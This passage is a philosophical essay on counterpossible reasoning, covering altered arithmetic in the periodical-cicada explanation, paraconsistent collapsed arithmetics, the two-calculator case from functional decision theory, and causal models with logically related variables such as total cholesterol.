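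She asks what would happen to Goldbach's conjecture. The new even number, 13, satisfies it because 13 is the sum of the primes 2 and 11. But 13 is no longer prime, so 26, for example, needs a different pair of primes, such as 3 + 23, instead of 13 + 13.

Her other example works the same way. Suppose that 504 were not even. Since 504 = 252 × 2, and a product with an even factor is even, 2 would not be even, and so not divisible by 2. Changing multiplication so that 252 × 2 is some other number avoids this, but Kasirzadeh asks what 504 would then equal. 504 could still be 503 + 1, or 8 × 63. As with 12 under ⊗, it would no longer be twice anything, and the rule that a product with an even factor is even would fail.

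Baron and colleagues anticipate that removing one contradiction may produce others. They reply that we need only deal with those that matter to the counterfactual, pushing "the lump in the carpet" away from the area of interest. Similarly, when we suppose that Suzy did not throw the rock, we don't ask how her arm could have moved without throwing it. The comparison works only if we also stop holding fixed the facts that produce the other contradictions, because in classical logic a contradiction anywhere among the facts held fixed implies every sentence, including those about cicadas. The altered multiplication contains no contradiction, so it doesn't need this defence. Its difficulty is that many laws no longer hold, and Kasirzadeh is right that Baron and colleagues do not say which ones remain.

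### One altered product or one broken step

Peano's axioms also define multiplication step by step, with the rules x × 0 = 0 and x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x. For multiples of 2, the second rule becomes 2 × (n + 1) = 2 × n + 2, so each product is 2 more than the one before. There are at least two ways to fit 2 × 6 = 13 into this sequence.

| n | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × n, ordinary | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
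| One altered product | 8 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| One broken step | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

The middle row shows Baron and colleagues' proposal. It changes a single product but breaks the rule twice, because the sequence goes up by 3 to reach 13 and then by only 1 to reach 14. The bottom row breaks the rule once, between 10 and 13, and follows it from then on, so 2 × 7 is 15 and every later product is also 1 too high. The middle row is the smaller change if we count altered products, but the bottom row is smaller if we count broken steps.

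The bottom row shows what an intervention would produce in a model where an equation computes each product from the previous one. Setting the product for 6 to 13 makes the later products 15, 17, 19 and so on. This assumes that later products depend on earlier ones and not the other way round.

Someone who wants to break only one rule can still choose where to break it. They could let 2 × 0 be 1 and obey the step rule everywhere, which would give the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13. Then 2 × 6 would be 13 as required, but every earlier product would be wrong too. Breaking a rule as late as possible keeps more of the ordinary products, much as a counterfactual about Suzy's throw keeps the past as it was until just before she throws.

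The change may also spread beyond the multiples of 2. If 2 × 7 is 15 and the order of the factors still doesn't matter, 7 × 2 must also be 15. Multiples of 7 go up by 7 each time, so 7 × 3 becomes 22 and 7 × 4 becomes 29. The change reaches the multiples of every number from 2 upwards in this way. To prevent this, one can keep 7 × 2 at 14 and accept that order matters, or break the step rule a second time for the multiples of 7.

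### A 13 with only one factor

Kasirzadeh suggests another way for 13 not to be prime. A prime number has exactly two factors, 1 and itself, so 13 could lose itself as a factor instead of gaining 2 and 6. In later work, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley recommend holding fixed as many intrinsic properties as possible of whatever the supposition is about. Kasirzadeh counts two changes to 13 if it gains 2 and 6 but only one if it loses a factor, so that alternative should be closer to actual arithmetic.

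The answer depends on which change one chooses, because if 13 had fewer factors, cicadas would have no reason to avoid a 13-year cycle. Kasirzadeh suspects that Baron and colleagues chose their altered multiplication because it gives the answer they expected.

Baron and colleagues' conditional about the cicadas specifies that 13 has the factors 2 and 6 in addition to 1 and 13, so her rival does not satisfy its if-clause. The rival is relevant to their other, vaguer supposition that 13 is not prime, which leaves its other factors unspecified.

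Her count is also open to question. If 1 is the only factor of 13, then 1 times some number is 13. That number is also a factor, provided the order of multiplication makes no difference, so it must be 1 too. Then 1 × 1 would have to be 13, and 1 × 13 would have to be something other than 13. That alters two products, while ⊗ alters one. The rival is the smaller change if we count the factors that 13 gains or loses, but not if we count altered products.

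The suspicion that the choice is ad hoc is harder to answer. Baron and colleagues say that they assume the truth values of their counterfactuals and look for a procedure that yields them. This is a reasonable way to work out what someone who accepts those counterfactuals must be holding fixed, but it cannot help an agent who doesn't yet know what would follow if her function returned "two boxes".

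### Allowing the contradiction

One could also keep all of ordinary arithmetic, add that 2 × 6 = 13, and tolerate the contradiction. This fails in classical logic, where a contradiction implies every statement. Given A, one may infer "A or B" for any B, and given "not A" as well, one may infer B. Paraconsistent logics block this argument by giving up its last step, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* explains. Baron and colleagues mention such logics but see no need for them here.

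Some suppositions remain unacceptable even in paraconsistent logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* says that someone doing inconsistent arithmetic should still reject a hypothesis that makes all numbers identical. So it matters how many other numbers become identical if 12 and 13 are identical.

On a clock face, eleven o'clock plus two hours is one o'clock, because the clock treats numbers that differ by 12 as the same. The logician Graham Priest studied finite arithmetics that treat numbers as the same in this way, but in which the numbers also remain different. Tedder (2021), in *On Consistency and Decidability in Some Paraconsistent Arithmetics*, defines them by a starting number m and a period n. Each number below m is in its own class. From m on, two numbers are in the same class if they differ by a multiple of n. One adds or multiplies classes by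 adding or multiplying their members.

For 12 and 13 to share a class, the period must be 1. The way to keep as many numbers apart as possible is then to start at 12. The numbers from 0 to 11 stay separate, and 12, 13, 14 and all later numbers form a single class. An equation between two classes is true if some number in one equals some number in the other, and false if some number in one differs from some number in the other. It can therefore be both. This arithmetic gives the following results:

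| Equation | Value |
|---|---|
| 2 × 5 = 10 | true only |
| 2 × 5 = 13 | false only |
| 2 × 6 = 12 | true and false |
| 2 × 6 = 13 | true and false |
| 2 × 6 = 1,000,000 | true and false |
| 6,288 + 1,048 = 12 | true and false |

Every statement that is true in the original arithmetic stays true in the collapsed one, by a general result that Tedder cites, the Collapse Lemma. But Vermeir points out that the lemma allows a true statement to become false as well. Even 12 = 12 is now both true and false, because the class of 12 contains numbers that differ from each other.

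A false identity such as 12 = 13 spreads upwards because one can add 1 to both sides, which gives 13 = 14, then 14 = 15, and so on without end. Spreading downwards would require Peano's axiom that if x + 1 = y + 1, then x = y. Vermeir shows that if one can apply this axiom in the usual way, a single false identity leads step by step down to 0 = 1.

Priest uses a logic called LP, which prevents this by weakening "if". In LP, "if A, then B" means only "not A, or B". So "if 12 = 13, then 11 = 12" is true, because 12 = 13 is false as well as true. But 11 = 12 is only false, so modus ponens, the inference from "if A, then B" and A to B, is invalid in LP. Tedder (2014) notes in *Axioms for Finite Collapse Models of Arithmetic* that LP also gives up almost all the other usual inferences with conditionals, which makes it ill-suited to ordinary reasoning from axioms.

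Collapsing the numbers from 12 upward changes much more than one product. Every number except 0 becomes a factor of 13, because every such number has multiples in that range. Baron and colleagues want the consequences of giving 13 the factors 2 and 6 to differ from those of giving it 19 and 23, but the collapse gives it all four together. Vermeir reports that Priest places the collapse at a number too large to have any physical meaning, so that it would not disturb everyday sums, whereas a collapse at 12 would disturb many of them.

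Another inconsistent arithmetic, which starts the collapse at 5, also makes 12 = 13 true, but it adds contradictions about the numbers from 5 to 11 that the supposition does not require. Vermeir objects that LP allows these unneeded contradictions, and proposes a logic that interprets the assumptions as consistently as possible. Priest had conjectured that essentially all LP models of the truths of arithmetic come from merging numbers into classes, but Paris and Sirokofskich refuted this in *On LP-Models of Arithmetic* (2008). Still, whenever identity allows one to add 1 to both sides, accepting 12 = 13 means accepting 13 = 14, 14 = 15, and so on.

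Kasirzadeh objects that adopting a paraconsistent logic does not show that the contradiction "13 is prime and not prime" is harmless. The logic separates contradictions that can be contained from those that lead to absurdity, and someone still has to show that this one can be contained. She compares the case to early calculus. To find the rate of change of x², mathematicians divided (x + ε)² − x² by ε, which gave 2x + ε, and then set ε to zero. They treated ε as nonzero while dividing and as zero afterwards, and got sound results because they were careful about when to use each assumption. Their success does not justify inconsistent mathematics in general.

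The collapsed arithmetic partly answers her, since it is a definite structure in which 13 has the factors 2 and 6 but 0 = 1 is not true. But she also asks why such a structure is relevant to what would have happened to the cicadas, which the collapsed arithmetic does not explain. "13 is prime" is both true and false in it, so it is unclear whether someone who reasons from it has supposed that 13 is not prime, or only that 13 is both prime and not prime.

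### What a smallest change can mean

The procedure of Baron and colleagues ends at a maximal set of facts that one can hold fixed. "Maximal" here means that one can't add any further fact to the set without contradiction. It doesn't mean that the set is larger than every alternative. Consider four facts that together rule out 2 × 6 = 13, and what could hold if one gave up each of them:

| Fact given up | What could then hold |
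|---|---|
| 2 × 6 = 2 × 5 + 2 | The sequence jumps from 10 to 13 |
| 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 is 11, as when 2 × 0 is 1 |
| 10 + 2 = 12 | Addition changes, and 10 + 2 is 13 |
| 12 and 13 are different | 12 and 13 are the same number |

If we give up any one of the four facts, the other three are compatible with the supposition, and restoring the fourth brings back the contradiction. All four sets of three facts are therefore maximal, and none includes another. To call one change the smallest, we would have to decide which facts count for more, or what we are counting, and arithmetic doesn't determine that. But we can use arithmetic to work out what follows from any specified choice, and to rule out some combinations that look harmless, such as changing one product while keeping every law of multiplication.

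One way to make the choice definite is to specify how someone works out the altered result. Suppose a child adds 6,288 and 1,048 in columns, starting with 8 + 8. She would get 7,337 if 8 + 8 were 17 and the rest of the method stayed the same. Then 18 + 8 would be 27, but 6,288 + 1,049 would still be 7,337, because it starts with 8 + 9. If she instead counts up by ones from 6,288 and the count skips a number on the 1,048th step, 6,288 + 1,049 would be 7,338 and 18 + 8 would still be 26. If she looks up each sum in a table with one altered entry, neither of the other sums changes.

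## How an altered mathematical fact would reach the physical world

Specifying exactly which sums to change only gives us a different arithmetic. To draw conclusions about physical events, such as what a calculator would display or when an insect would emerge from the ground, we also have to say how those events depend on numbers.

### Structural mappings

Baron and colleagues treat the numbers as one structure and the physical world as another. If nothing links the two, changing arithmetic does not require any physical fact to change. Some link must therefore stay in place when we suppose that arithmetic is different.

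The proposed link is a structural mapping, or morphism, which pairs things in one structure with things in another and preserves some of the relations among them. For example, one mapping pairs each number with an interval of that many years. Since 3 is less than 5, a three-year interval is shorter than a five-year one, and since 2 + 3 is 5, a two-year interval followed by a three-year one lasts five years. Mappings in science usually match the two structures only in part. For instance, numbers go on forever, so most are too large to match the lifespan of any insect.

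Scientists ordinarily use a mapping to describe physical things as they are. Baron and colleagues also require the mapping to hold after the numbers have changed, so the physical structure has to change to match. The more relations the mapping preserves, the more the physical structure must change. Apart from these changes, they keep the laws of nature, and usually the past up to some point, as fixed as the supposition allows.

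It is not obvious that a mapping can carry a mathematical change into the physical world. Baron and colleagues quote the philosopher Hartry Field, who distinguished two views of how numbers relate to physical things. On the moderate view, the relation is a convention that rests only on relations among physical things. A fence is 20 metres long because of how it compares with a metre rod, and we use the number 20 to record the comparison. If this view is right, changing the number gives no obvious reason to expect the fence to change, because we could record the same comparison differently. On the other view, which Field called "heavy duty" platonism, the relation between the fence and the number is a brute fact. Baron and colleagues do not choose between such views. They mention other possible links, such as logical entailment, and insist only that there must be one.

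### The 13-year cicadas

Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years and others every 17. In a well-known example from the philosopher Alan Baker, arithmetic helps to explain these numbers. Ecological conditions limit the cicadas to cycles of 12 to 18 years, and their predators are assumed to have periodic life cycles too. Cicadas do best if they rarely emerge in the same year as a predator. After a cicada and a predator emerge together, the number of years until they next do so is the lowest common multiple of their cycle lengths. The table gives this number for predators with two-year and three-year cycles.

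| Cicada's cycle in years | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years between meetings with a two-year predator | 12 | 26 | 14 | 30 | 16 | 34 | 18 |
| Years between meetings with a three-year predator | 12 | 39 | 42 | 15 | 48 | 51 | 18 |

After such a start, cicadas with a 13- or 17-year cycle meet the two-year predator at every second emergence and the three-year predator at every third. Cicadas with any other cycle in the range meet at least one of these predators every time they emerge.

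If the primeness of 13 helps to explain the 13-year cycle, changing it should make a difference to the cicadas, and irrelevant changes to the numbers should not. Baron and colleagues use four conditionals as a test:

| If … | … North American periodical cicadas would not have | Intended truth value |
|---|---|---|
| 13 had the factors 2 and 6 in addition to 1 and 13 | 13-year life cycles | True |
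| 17 had the factors 2 and 6 in addition to 1 and 17 | 17-year life cycles | True |
| 12 had the factors 5 and 7 in addition to 3 and 4 | 13-year life cycles | False |
| 13 had the factors 19 and 23 in addition to 1 and 13 | 13-year life cycles | False |

In the first conditional, multiplication changes so that 2 times 6 is 13, but the mapping between numbers and years stays the same. A 13-year interval would then divide into six two-year segments or two six-year segments. Cicadas with a 13-year cycle would overlap with predators that have two-year and six-year cycles, so cicadas would not evolve that cycle. The second conditional works the same way.

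In the third, a 12-year cycle becomes an even worse choice, but a 13-year cycle is as good as before. In the fourth, a 13-year interval would divide into 19-year and 23-year segments. Baron and colleagues say this would not matter, because ecological constraints rule out predators with such long cycles.

### The causal model of the cicadas

Baron and colleagues also put the explanation into a causal model with 20 variables, lettered A to T. Each stands for a statement and has the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The exogenous variables all start at 1. Every other variable takes the minimum of the values that feed into it, so it is true only if all its inputs are true. These seven variables show how the model works (two numbers are coprime if their only common factor is 1):

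- D: animals with cycles of x and y years reproduce at the same time at common multiples of x and y.
- I: the cicadas have a predator with a two-year cycle.
- P: 13 is prime.
- Q: 17 is prime.
- R: any prime is coprime with all other numbers.
- S: neither 13 nor 17 shares a factor above 1 with 2 or 3. Its equation is S = min(P, Q, R).
- T: cicadas will evolve life cycles of 13 and 17 years.

The intervention do(I = 0) removes the two-year predator, and T falls to 0. Without that predator, a 14-year cycle might work just as well, provided there was no seven-year predator either. The intervention do(S = 0) replaces the equation for S and leaves P, Q and R at 1, and T again falls to 0. The procedure is the same, although I is about insects and S is about numbers. In the usual causal models, however, P, Q, R and S could only have the value 1. Halpern's *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) concludes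 that mathematical facts in such models could not be part of an explanation under the standard definition, because an explanation should tell people something they did not already know.

The model needs a second intervention to produce all four verdicts. If 13 had the factors 19 and 23, it would not be prime, so P would be 0. S and T would then be 0 too, which makes the fourth conditional true when it should be false. The second intervention avoids this by holding S at 1, on the ground that 13 would still be coprime with 2 and 3. Baron and colleagues call the model extremely simplified and admit that some of its equations are more realistic than others.

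The honeycomb model works in the same way as the cicada model but has only three variables. A stands for the claim that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter. B stands for the claim that evolution pushes bees to build the largest cells with the least wax. C stands for the claim that bees will evolve to build hexagonal cells, and its equation is C = min(A, B), so setting A to 0 makes C 0. But the equation simply assumes that bees would evolve differently if the geometry changed. In the cicada model, much of the corresponding assumption is in D, which ties the dates when animals reproduce to multiplication.

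### Counting the years

One can test D by counting, though the following calculation does not come from Baron and colleagues. Suppose a predator emerges every two years, a cicada emerges every 13 years, and both emerge in year 0. The predator returns in years 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, so it misses the cicadas in year 13. They next meet in year 26, as they would under ordinary arithmetic.

Altering the product of 2 and 6 changes none of these dates, because each comes from adding 2 or 13 to the one before, and the alteration leaves addition unchanged. A six-year predator also misses year 13, since it emerges in years 12 and 18. By this count the first conditional is false, because a 13-year cycle is as safe as before. The second is also false, because the two-year predator emerges in years 16 and 18 but not in year 17.

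In ordinary arithmetic, adding 2 six times gives the same number as multiplying 2 by 6, so saying that the predator emerges at multiples of 2 is equivalent to saying that it waits two years each time. Under the altered multiplication, the two descriptions no longer give all the same emergence years. Baron and colleagues reach their verdict by keeping the first description. But a predator can multiply its cycle by 6 only by going through it six times.

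They could answer that the mapping forces time itself to change, so that six two-year segments would fill 13 years. But each segment consists of two single years, so twelve single years laid end to end would have to fill the same interval as thirteen. No physical structure can match both the altered multiplication and the unaltered addition unless some years are longer than others. An account that keeps the mapping in place therefore also has to specify which operations the mapping preserves.

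Altering addition as well does not immediately make the predator meet the cicadas more often. Suppose the predator's sequence has one broken step, from 10 to 13, and then continues 15, 17, 19 and so on. The predator meets the cicadas in years 13, 39 and 65 but misses them in years 26 and 52, so they still meet only once every 26 years. For the predator to be there at every emergence, its sequence would need an extra year in each 13-year cycle.

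In *A Scheme Foiled*, Povich considers how 13- and 17-year life cycles could stop minimising cicadas' meetings with predators. He suggests that cicadas or entire years might appear or disappear at certain times. He considers such a world physically impossible but not mathematically impossible. If he is right, one can describe the change that would harm the cicadas without altering any theorem.

### Which mappings stay in place

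The numbers map onto much more than years. Baron and colleagues consider what would happen if every such mapping stayed in place and the numbers changed so that squaring behaved like cubing. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance would reduce its strength to an eighth instead of a quarter. They say that galaxies would not form and cicadas would not exist.

They worry that changes on this scale could make their first two conditionals false. One might equally argue that all four would be true, since if cicadas didn't exist, they wouldn't have 13-year life cycles. On either view, the conditionals would no longer distinguish the factors that matter to cicadas from those that don't.

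The altered product in the cicada case is enough to cause this kind of trouble. The nucleus of an ordinary carbon atom contains six protons and six neutrons, or 2 × 6 particles. If the mapping between numbers and particles stayed the same, the nucleus would have to contain 13 particles. This would affect the cicadas and their predators, since they are made of carbon compounds.

Baron and colleagues reply that this holds too much fixed. They keep only the mapping between the natural numbers and the lengths of the cicadas' life cycles in years, and allow all other mappings to break. Presumably the mapping they keep must also cover the predators' life cycles, or nothing would follow about when cicadas and predators meet.

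Even when it includes the predators, the mapping for life cycles is hard to separate from the others. A year is one orbit of the Earth around the Sun, so six two-year cycles take 12 orbits. If the mapping for life cycles held but the one for orbits broke, six two-year cycles would fill 13 years of a cicada's life while the Earth went round the Sun only 12 times.

Baron and colleagues do not try to justify keeping one mapping and dropping the others, because they take the truth values of their conditionals as given. They say that whoever wants to explain physical facts with such conditionals has to defend the choice.

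### Verdicts known in advance

Kasirzadeh argues that even with this choice, the procedure can fail to produce the intended verdicts. Her main example is the conditional about the factors 19 and 23, which Baron and colleagues want to be false. She objects that it comes out false only because of an ecological constraint, not because anyone has traced the effects of the altered number.

This part of the objection is weak, since ordinary counterfactuals also depend on background facts. Whether the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw depends on whether anyone else was throwing rocks. A bigger problem for Baron and colleagues is that the constraint they list in the explanation limits the cicadas' cycles but not the predators', so they need a further constraint on predators to get the verdict they want.

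Kasirzadeh also argues that the 18-year limit might not hold under the supposition. If a 13-year interval contained a 23-year one, cicadas that could live for 13 years could also live for at least 23. The limit might therefore rise, and predators could have 19- or 23-year cycles after all. The conditional would then be true. Baron and colleagues have to explain why the mapping carries the altered factors over to the cicadas' life cycles but not to the limit, which is also measured in years.

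Her third objection is that altering the number has no explanatory benefit. We can consider ways Suzy might not have thrown the rock, simulate similar cases, and use what we learn to predict or control what happens to bottles. We can't do this with a 13 that is not prime, and readers must rely on intuition to judge the effect on the cicadas. In the year count, the usual verdict no longer follows if we keep the predator's two-year wait fixed instead of the statement about common multiples. This gives some support to her suspicion that Baron and colleagues fitted the altered multiplication to the answer they expected.

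She would rather vary the ecology than the arithmetic. If conditions had limited the cicadas to cycles of 14 to 16 years, they would not have had 13-year cycles. This approach draws on the philosopher Marc Lange and treats the primeness of 13 as a constraint on what could have happened. But her conditional would be true whether or not 13 was prime, because 13 lies outside the new range, so it shows only that the range matters. Comparing 13 with 14, 15 and 16 under ordinary arithmetic, as in the table of meetings above, better shows what primeness contributes.

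In *Counterfactual scheming*, Baron (2020) came to think that the counterfactual approach also fails to separate cases where mathematics explains a physical fact from cases where scientists merely use it to calculate one. Povich discusses a standard case of mere calculation, in which a flagpole 12.59 feet tall casts a 15-foot shadow when the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon. If the tangent of 40 degrees had not been 12.59/15, the shadow would not have been 15 feet long. Yet the shadow has that length because of the pole and the light, and trigonometry only lets us work it out. If a fixed mapping makes the cicada conditional true, it will also make the flagpole conditional true.

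Baron's solution is to count a conditional as explanatory only if it fits a general pattern that also holds for systems under different physical laws. He pairs the cicadas with an engine whose large gears wear out the small ones least if they have 13 or 17 teeth. The pattern's generality also must not come from an underlying physical change that we could suppose instead. Povich answers that there is such a change in both cases, namely in how often the two cycles coincide. He thinks altering the numbers affects the cicadas only by altering this frequency, so we could suppose that the cicadas met their predators more or less often without changing any mathematics.

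Kuorikoski's *There Are No Mathematical Explanations* (2022) goes further and denies that anyone can explain how physical phenomena could depend on mathematical properties. According to Povich, one of its arguments is that when we suppose arithmetic is different, we cannot tell whether we are imagining a change in the same numbers or a different structure. If it is a different structure, then in supposing that life cycles match it, we are supposing something about life cycles, and the numbers have not changed.

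### Two calculators

The same choice arises for the two calculators that Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce functional decision theory. The calculators are on opposite sides of the globe, and both display 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent who imagines a different output of her decision function to imagine changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend on" it, which roughly means whatever computes the function and whatever follows from the result. If the sum were different, both displays would therefore change, and so would the notes of a scribe who copies one of them down. If both calculators happened to be pink, their colour would not change.

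Suppose first that we hold the calculators' circuits and the laws of physics fixed. A binary calculator adds two numbers digit by digit, starting from the last. In binary, 6,288 and 1,048 both end in 0, while 7,337 ends in 1. The circuit for the last digit receives two 0s and, under the actual laws, outputs a 0. Both calculators therefore still display 7,336, and the only effect of altering the sum is that this answer is now wrong.

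*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a similar conflict for an agent. She takes action X and later simulates her own decision algorithm, which outputs X when given the observations she had at the time. She would like to believe that she could have taken action Y under the same laws of physics. In a world where she does, the algorithm outputs Y. But the algorithm can give only one output for those observations, and she knows that it is X, so this imagined world is logically incoherent.

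One could allow the laws to fail briefly inside each calculator, much as Lewis allows a small miracle to stop Suzy from throwing the rock. But if the circuit for the last digit output a 1 whenever it received two 0s, the calculator would also display 5 for 2 + 2. So the failure would have to occur only when the other circuits were handling the digits of 6,288 and 1,048, although the circuit for the last digit receives no signal from them. The same failure would also have to occur in the other calculator, though nothing physically connects the two.

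Now suppose instead that the displays follow the altered sum. There is then no reason for the change to affect only the two calculators. Every till, spreadsheet and person adding 6,288 and 1,048 correctly would get 7,337. Every earlier addition of these numbers would also have come out differently, because the sum is not tied to a particular time.

An altered sum may also affect devices that were not built to add. A scale loaded with 6,288 and 1,048 grams reads 7,336 grams. If that reading also followed the altered sum, a gram of matter would have to come from nowhere. To prevent this, one has to explain why a calculator computes the sum and a scale does not.

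One could reply here as Baron and colleagues did about cicadas, by keeping the mapping between the sum and the two displays and letting every other mapping break. Both calculators would then display 7,337, while a third calculator of the same make beside one of them would display 7,336. This gives the intended answer, but only to someone who already knows which two devices should agree. An agent facing a predictor wants to find out whether the prediction would change with her act, so she can't use a rule that requires her to know this first.

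### Devices described only as working adders

Perhaps the trouble comes from describing the calculators in too much detail. Yudkowsky and Soares call them "well-functioning" and allow for errors, such as those caused by a cosmic ray striking a circuit. They don't describe how the circuits work, and the two calculators may differ in design. If we hold fixed only that each device is a working adder, then each would display 7,337 if the sum were 7,337.

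Leaving out the circuits does not tell us what would happen to them. *Why are counterfactuals elusive* illustrates a similar problem by asking what people would do if it were raining, and imagining that a rain cloud replaces a cube of the atmosphere. People would be alarmed to see a cloud appear out of nowhere, which is not what we meant to ask about. A change in an everyday variable such as the weather may correspond to many physical changes, or to none that matches what we had in mind.

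Both calculators could display 7,337 if engineers had given them a circuit that produces that result for this one pair of numbers and is otherwise normal. Such circuits are possible without any change to arithmetic, so we still need a reason to think that the altered sum would bring them about. One possible reason is that engineers aim to build devices that give correct sums, and so would have built different ones. But all other engineers would have done the same, so every other adder would change as well.

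The phrase "working adder" can also mean two things. In the ordinary sense, a working adder is a device that displays correct sums. Both calculators are working adders in this sense, but with their present circuits they would not be if the sum were 7,337. In a stronger sense, a working adder is a device that would display the sum whatever the sum was. This sense implies that both displays would change, but only because its definition includes the conditional we wanted to establish. Baron and colleagues note the same danger for the link between mathematics and the world. If that link is a relation of counterfactual dependence, using it to evaluate counterfactuals may be circular.

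One can still write a causal model with variables for the sum and for each display, and equations that set each display equal to the sum. The intervention do(Sum = 7,337) then changes both displays, and the model leaves out the circuits, the scales and all other adders. This model is useful to someone who already accepts its equations, but it gives someone who thinks the calculators would still have displayed 7,336 no reason to accept them.

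## What causal models require of logically related variables

The model with one variable for a sum and one for each calculator's display contains a single mathematical fact. Suppose we add a second, the sum of the same two numbers in the opposite order, 1,048 + 6,288. In a standard causal model we could then set one sum to 7,337 and leave the other at 7,336, although the order of addition doesn't affect the result. People who build causal models normally avoid variables that are logically connected in this way, even when the variables aren't mathematical.

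### Independent fixability

In a standard causal model, one can intervene on several variables at once and give each of them any value in its range. This makes sense only if logic, mathematics and the definitions of the variables allow every combination of values, including unusual ones. The philosopher James Woodward calls this requirement independent fixability. A barometer's reading normally follows the air pressure, but someone could hold the needle still while the pressure fell, so these two variables meet the requirement.

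Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give an example of two variables that can't be set independently. Martha says "hello" loudly. One variable records whether she says "hello", and the other whether she says "hello" loudly. Setting the first to "no" and the second to "yes" is meaningless, because nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying it.

Such a pair can also make a logical connection look like a causal one. If Martha had not said "hello", she would not have said it loudly, yet saying "hello" did not cause her to say it loudly. David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals, added a rule to deal with this: a cause and its effect must not be logically related. Halpern and Hitchcock think the rule looks ad hoc in Lewis's theory but has a clear justification in causal models, where it prevents variables from being set to meaningless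 combinations of values.

They also want the values of any single variable to exclude one another. A variable whose only values are "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and "Billy's rock hits the bottle" can't represent a case where both rocks hit. The two rules suggest fixing the model of Martha's greeting by using one variable with the values "silent", "soft" and "loud".

### Setting total cholesterol

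People sometimes want to keep logically related variables separate. Suppose a patient has 130 milligrams of LDL cholesterol per decilitre of blood and 50 of HDL cholesterol, for a total of 180, ignoring other kinds of cholesterol. LDL contributes to the build-up of plaque in the arteries, while HDL helps to prevent it. Doctors commonly report the total, so a model of heart disease might include all three numbers. But if we set LDL to 130, HDL to 50 and the total to 200, the total no longer equals the sum of LDL and HDL.

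Setting only the total to 200 leaves a different problem. LDL might rise to 150, which would be bad for the patient, or HDL might rise to 70, which would be good. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention ambiguous when the value it gives to one variable leaves open the values of the underlying causes. They illustrate this with invented figures:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
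|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In their example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, and about 48% of the population has heart disease. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could lower this rate to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on the method. Observing people whose total is already medium wouldn't help predict the result, because about 61% of them have heart disease, a rate that neither intervention would produce.

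Someone who doesn't know how the total will change can report both figures, assign probabilities to the ways of changing it, or say that the effect is unknown. Spirtes and Scheines warn that a randomised trial would give a single figure, and that the researchers couldn't tell from the trial that this figure depended on which drug they had used.

The ambiguity does not matter if the outcome depends only on the total. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 whenever the total is medium, whichever component is high. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone, because the probability of that disease could be 0.2 or 0.9, depending on the HDL level.

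One could leave the total out of the model. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some variables are better choices than others for causal analysis and proposes criteria for choosing them. However, a variable that is problematic in one model may be harmless in another. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that total cholesterol is harmless in a model whose only other variable is a dietary cause of LDL. It becomes problematic when the model includes diseases that LDL and HDL affect differently, and standard methods for inferring arrows from data can then get the arrows wrong. Their diagrams use a special arrow from the components to the total to show that the link is a matter of definition.

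If we keep the total in the model, we can't require everything else to stay fixed when we change it. The same issue arises for mental states, which many philosophers believe depend on brain states without being identical to them. If an intervention on a mental state had to leave the brain unchanged, no such intervention would be possible, and mental states would seem to cause nothing. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that this kind of reasoning makes mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, explicitly rejects the demand that the lower-level facts stay the same. Similarly, changing the total means letting at least one component change.

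### Constraints and disconnected variables

Woodward made his suggestions informally. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) formalize similar ideas by adding a set of allowed states to a causal model's variables and equations. A state gives every variable a value. In the cholesterol example, the allowed states are those in which LDL and HDL add up to the total. A statement about what an intervention would do is true if it holds in every allowed state that satisfies the equations left after the intervention.

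Not every variable needs an equation. Suppose the patient's diet fixes LDL at 130 and HDL at 50, and the total has no equation of its own. The constraint that the total equals LDL plus HDL then makes the total 180. If we set LDL to 150, the total becomes 200.

Setting the total to 200 directly does not work, because the equations still give 130 and 50 for its parts, and no allowed state fits all three numbers. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation, written disc(X), that removes the equation for X without giving X a new value. After that, only the constraint limits what X can be. Setting the total to 200 has these results:

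| Disconnected | LDL | HDL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No allowed state | No allowed state |
| LDL | 150 | 50 |
| HDL | 130 | 70 |
| LDL and HDL | Any two amounts that add up to 200 | |

Only the last row is ambiguous. In the second and third rows, the choice of what to disconnect says how the total changes.

The same operation can distinguish several ways of moving a point. A point 3 units to the right of the origin and 4 units above it is 5 units from the origin. Sliding it sideways until it is 4 units to the right would keep it 4 units up. Reaching the same horizontal position by moving directly away from the origin would leave it 5⅓ units up, and rotating around the origin would leave it 3 units up. In the model, these are three interventions that set the same variable to the same value but disconnect different variables. Rotation could not bring the point 6 units to the right, because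 it would stay 5 units from the origin.

When an intervention leaves no allowed state, every statement about its effects is true, just as every counterpossible is true under the closest-worlds rule. For example, it would be true that setting the total to 200 without disconnecting anything cures the patient, and also true that it kills the patient. Beckers and colleagues also define a weaker kind of statement, which is true if the result holds in at least one allowed state. When there are no allowed states, every statement of this kind is false, so neither kind distinguishes between outcomes.

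### Variables built from independent factors

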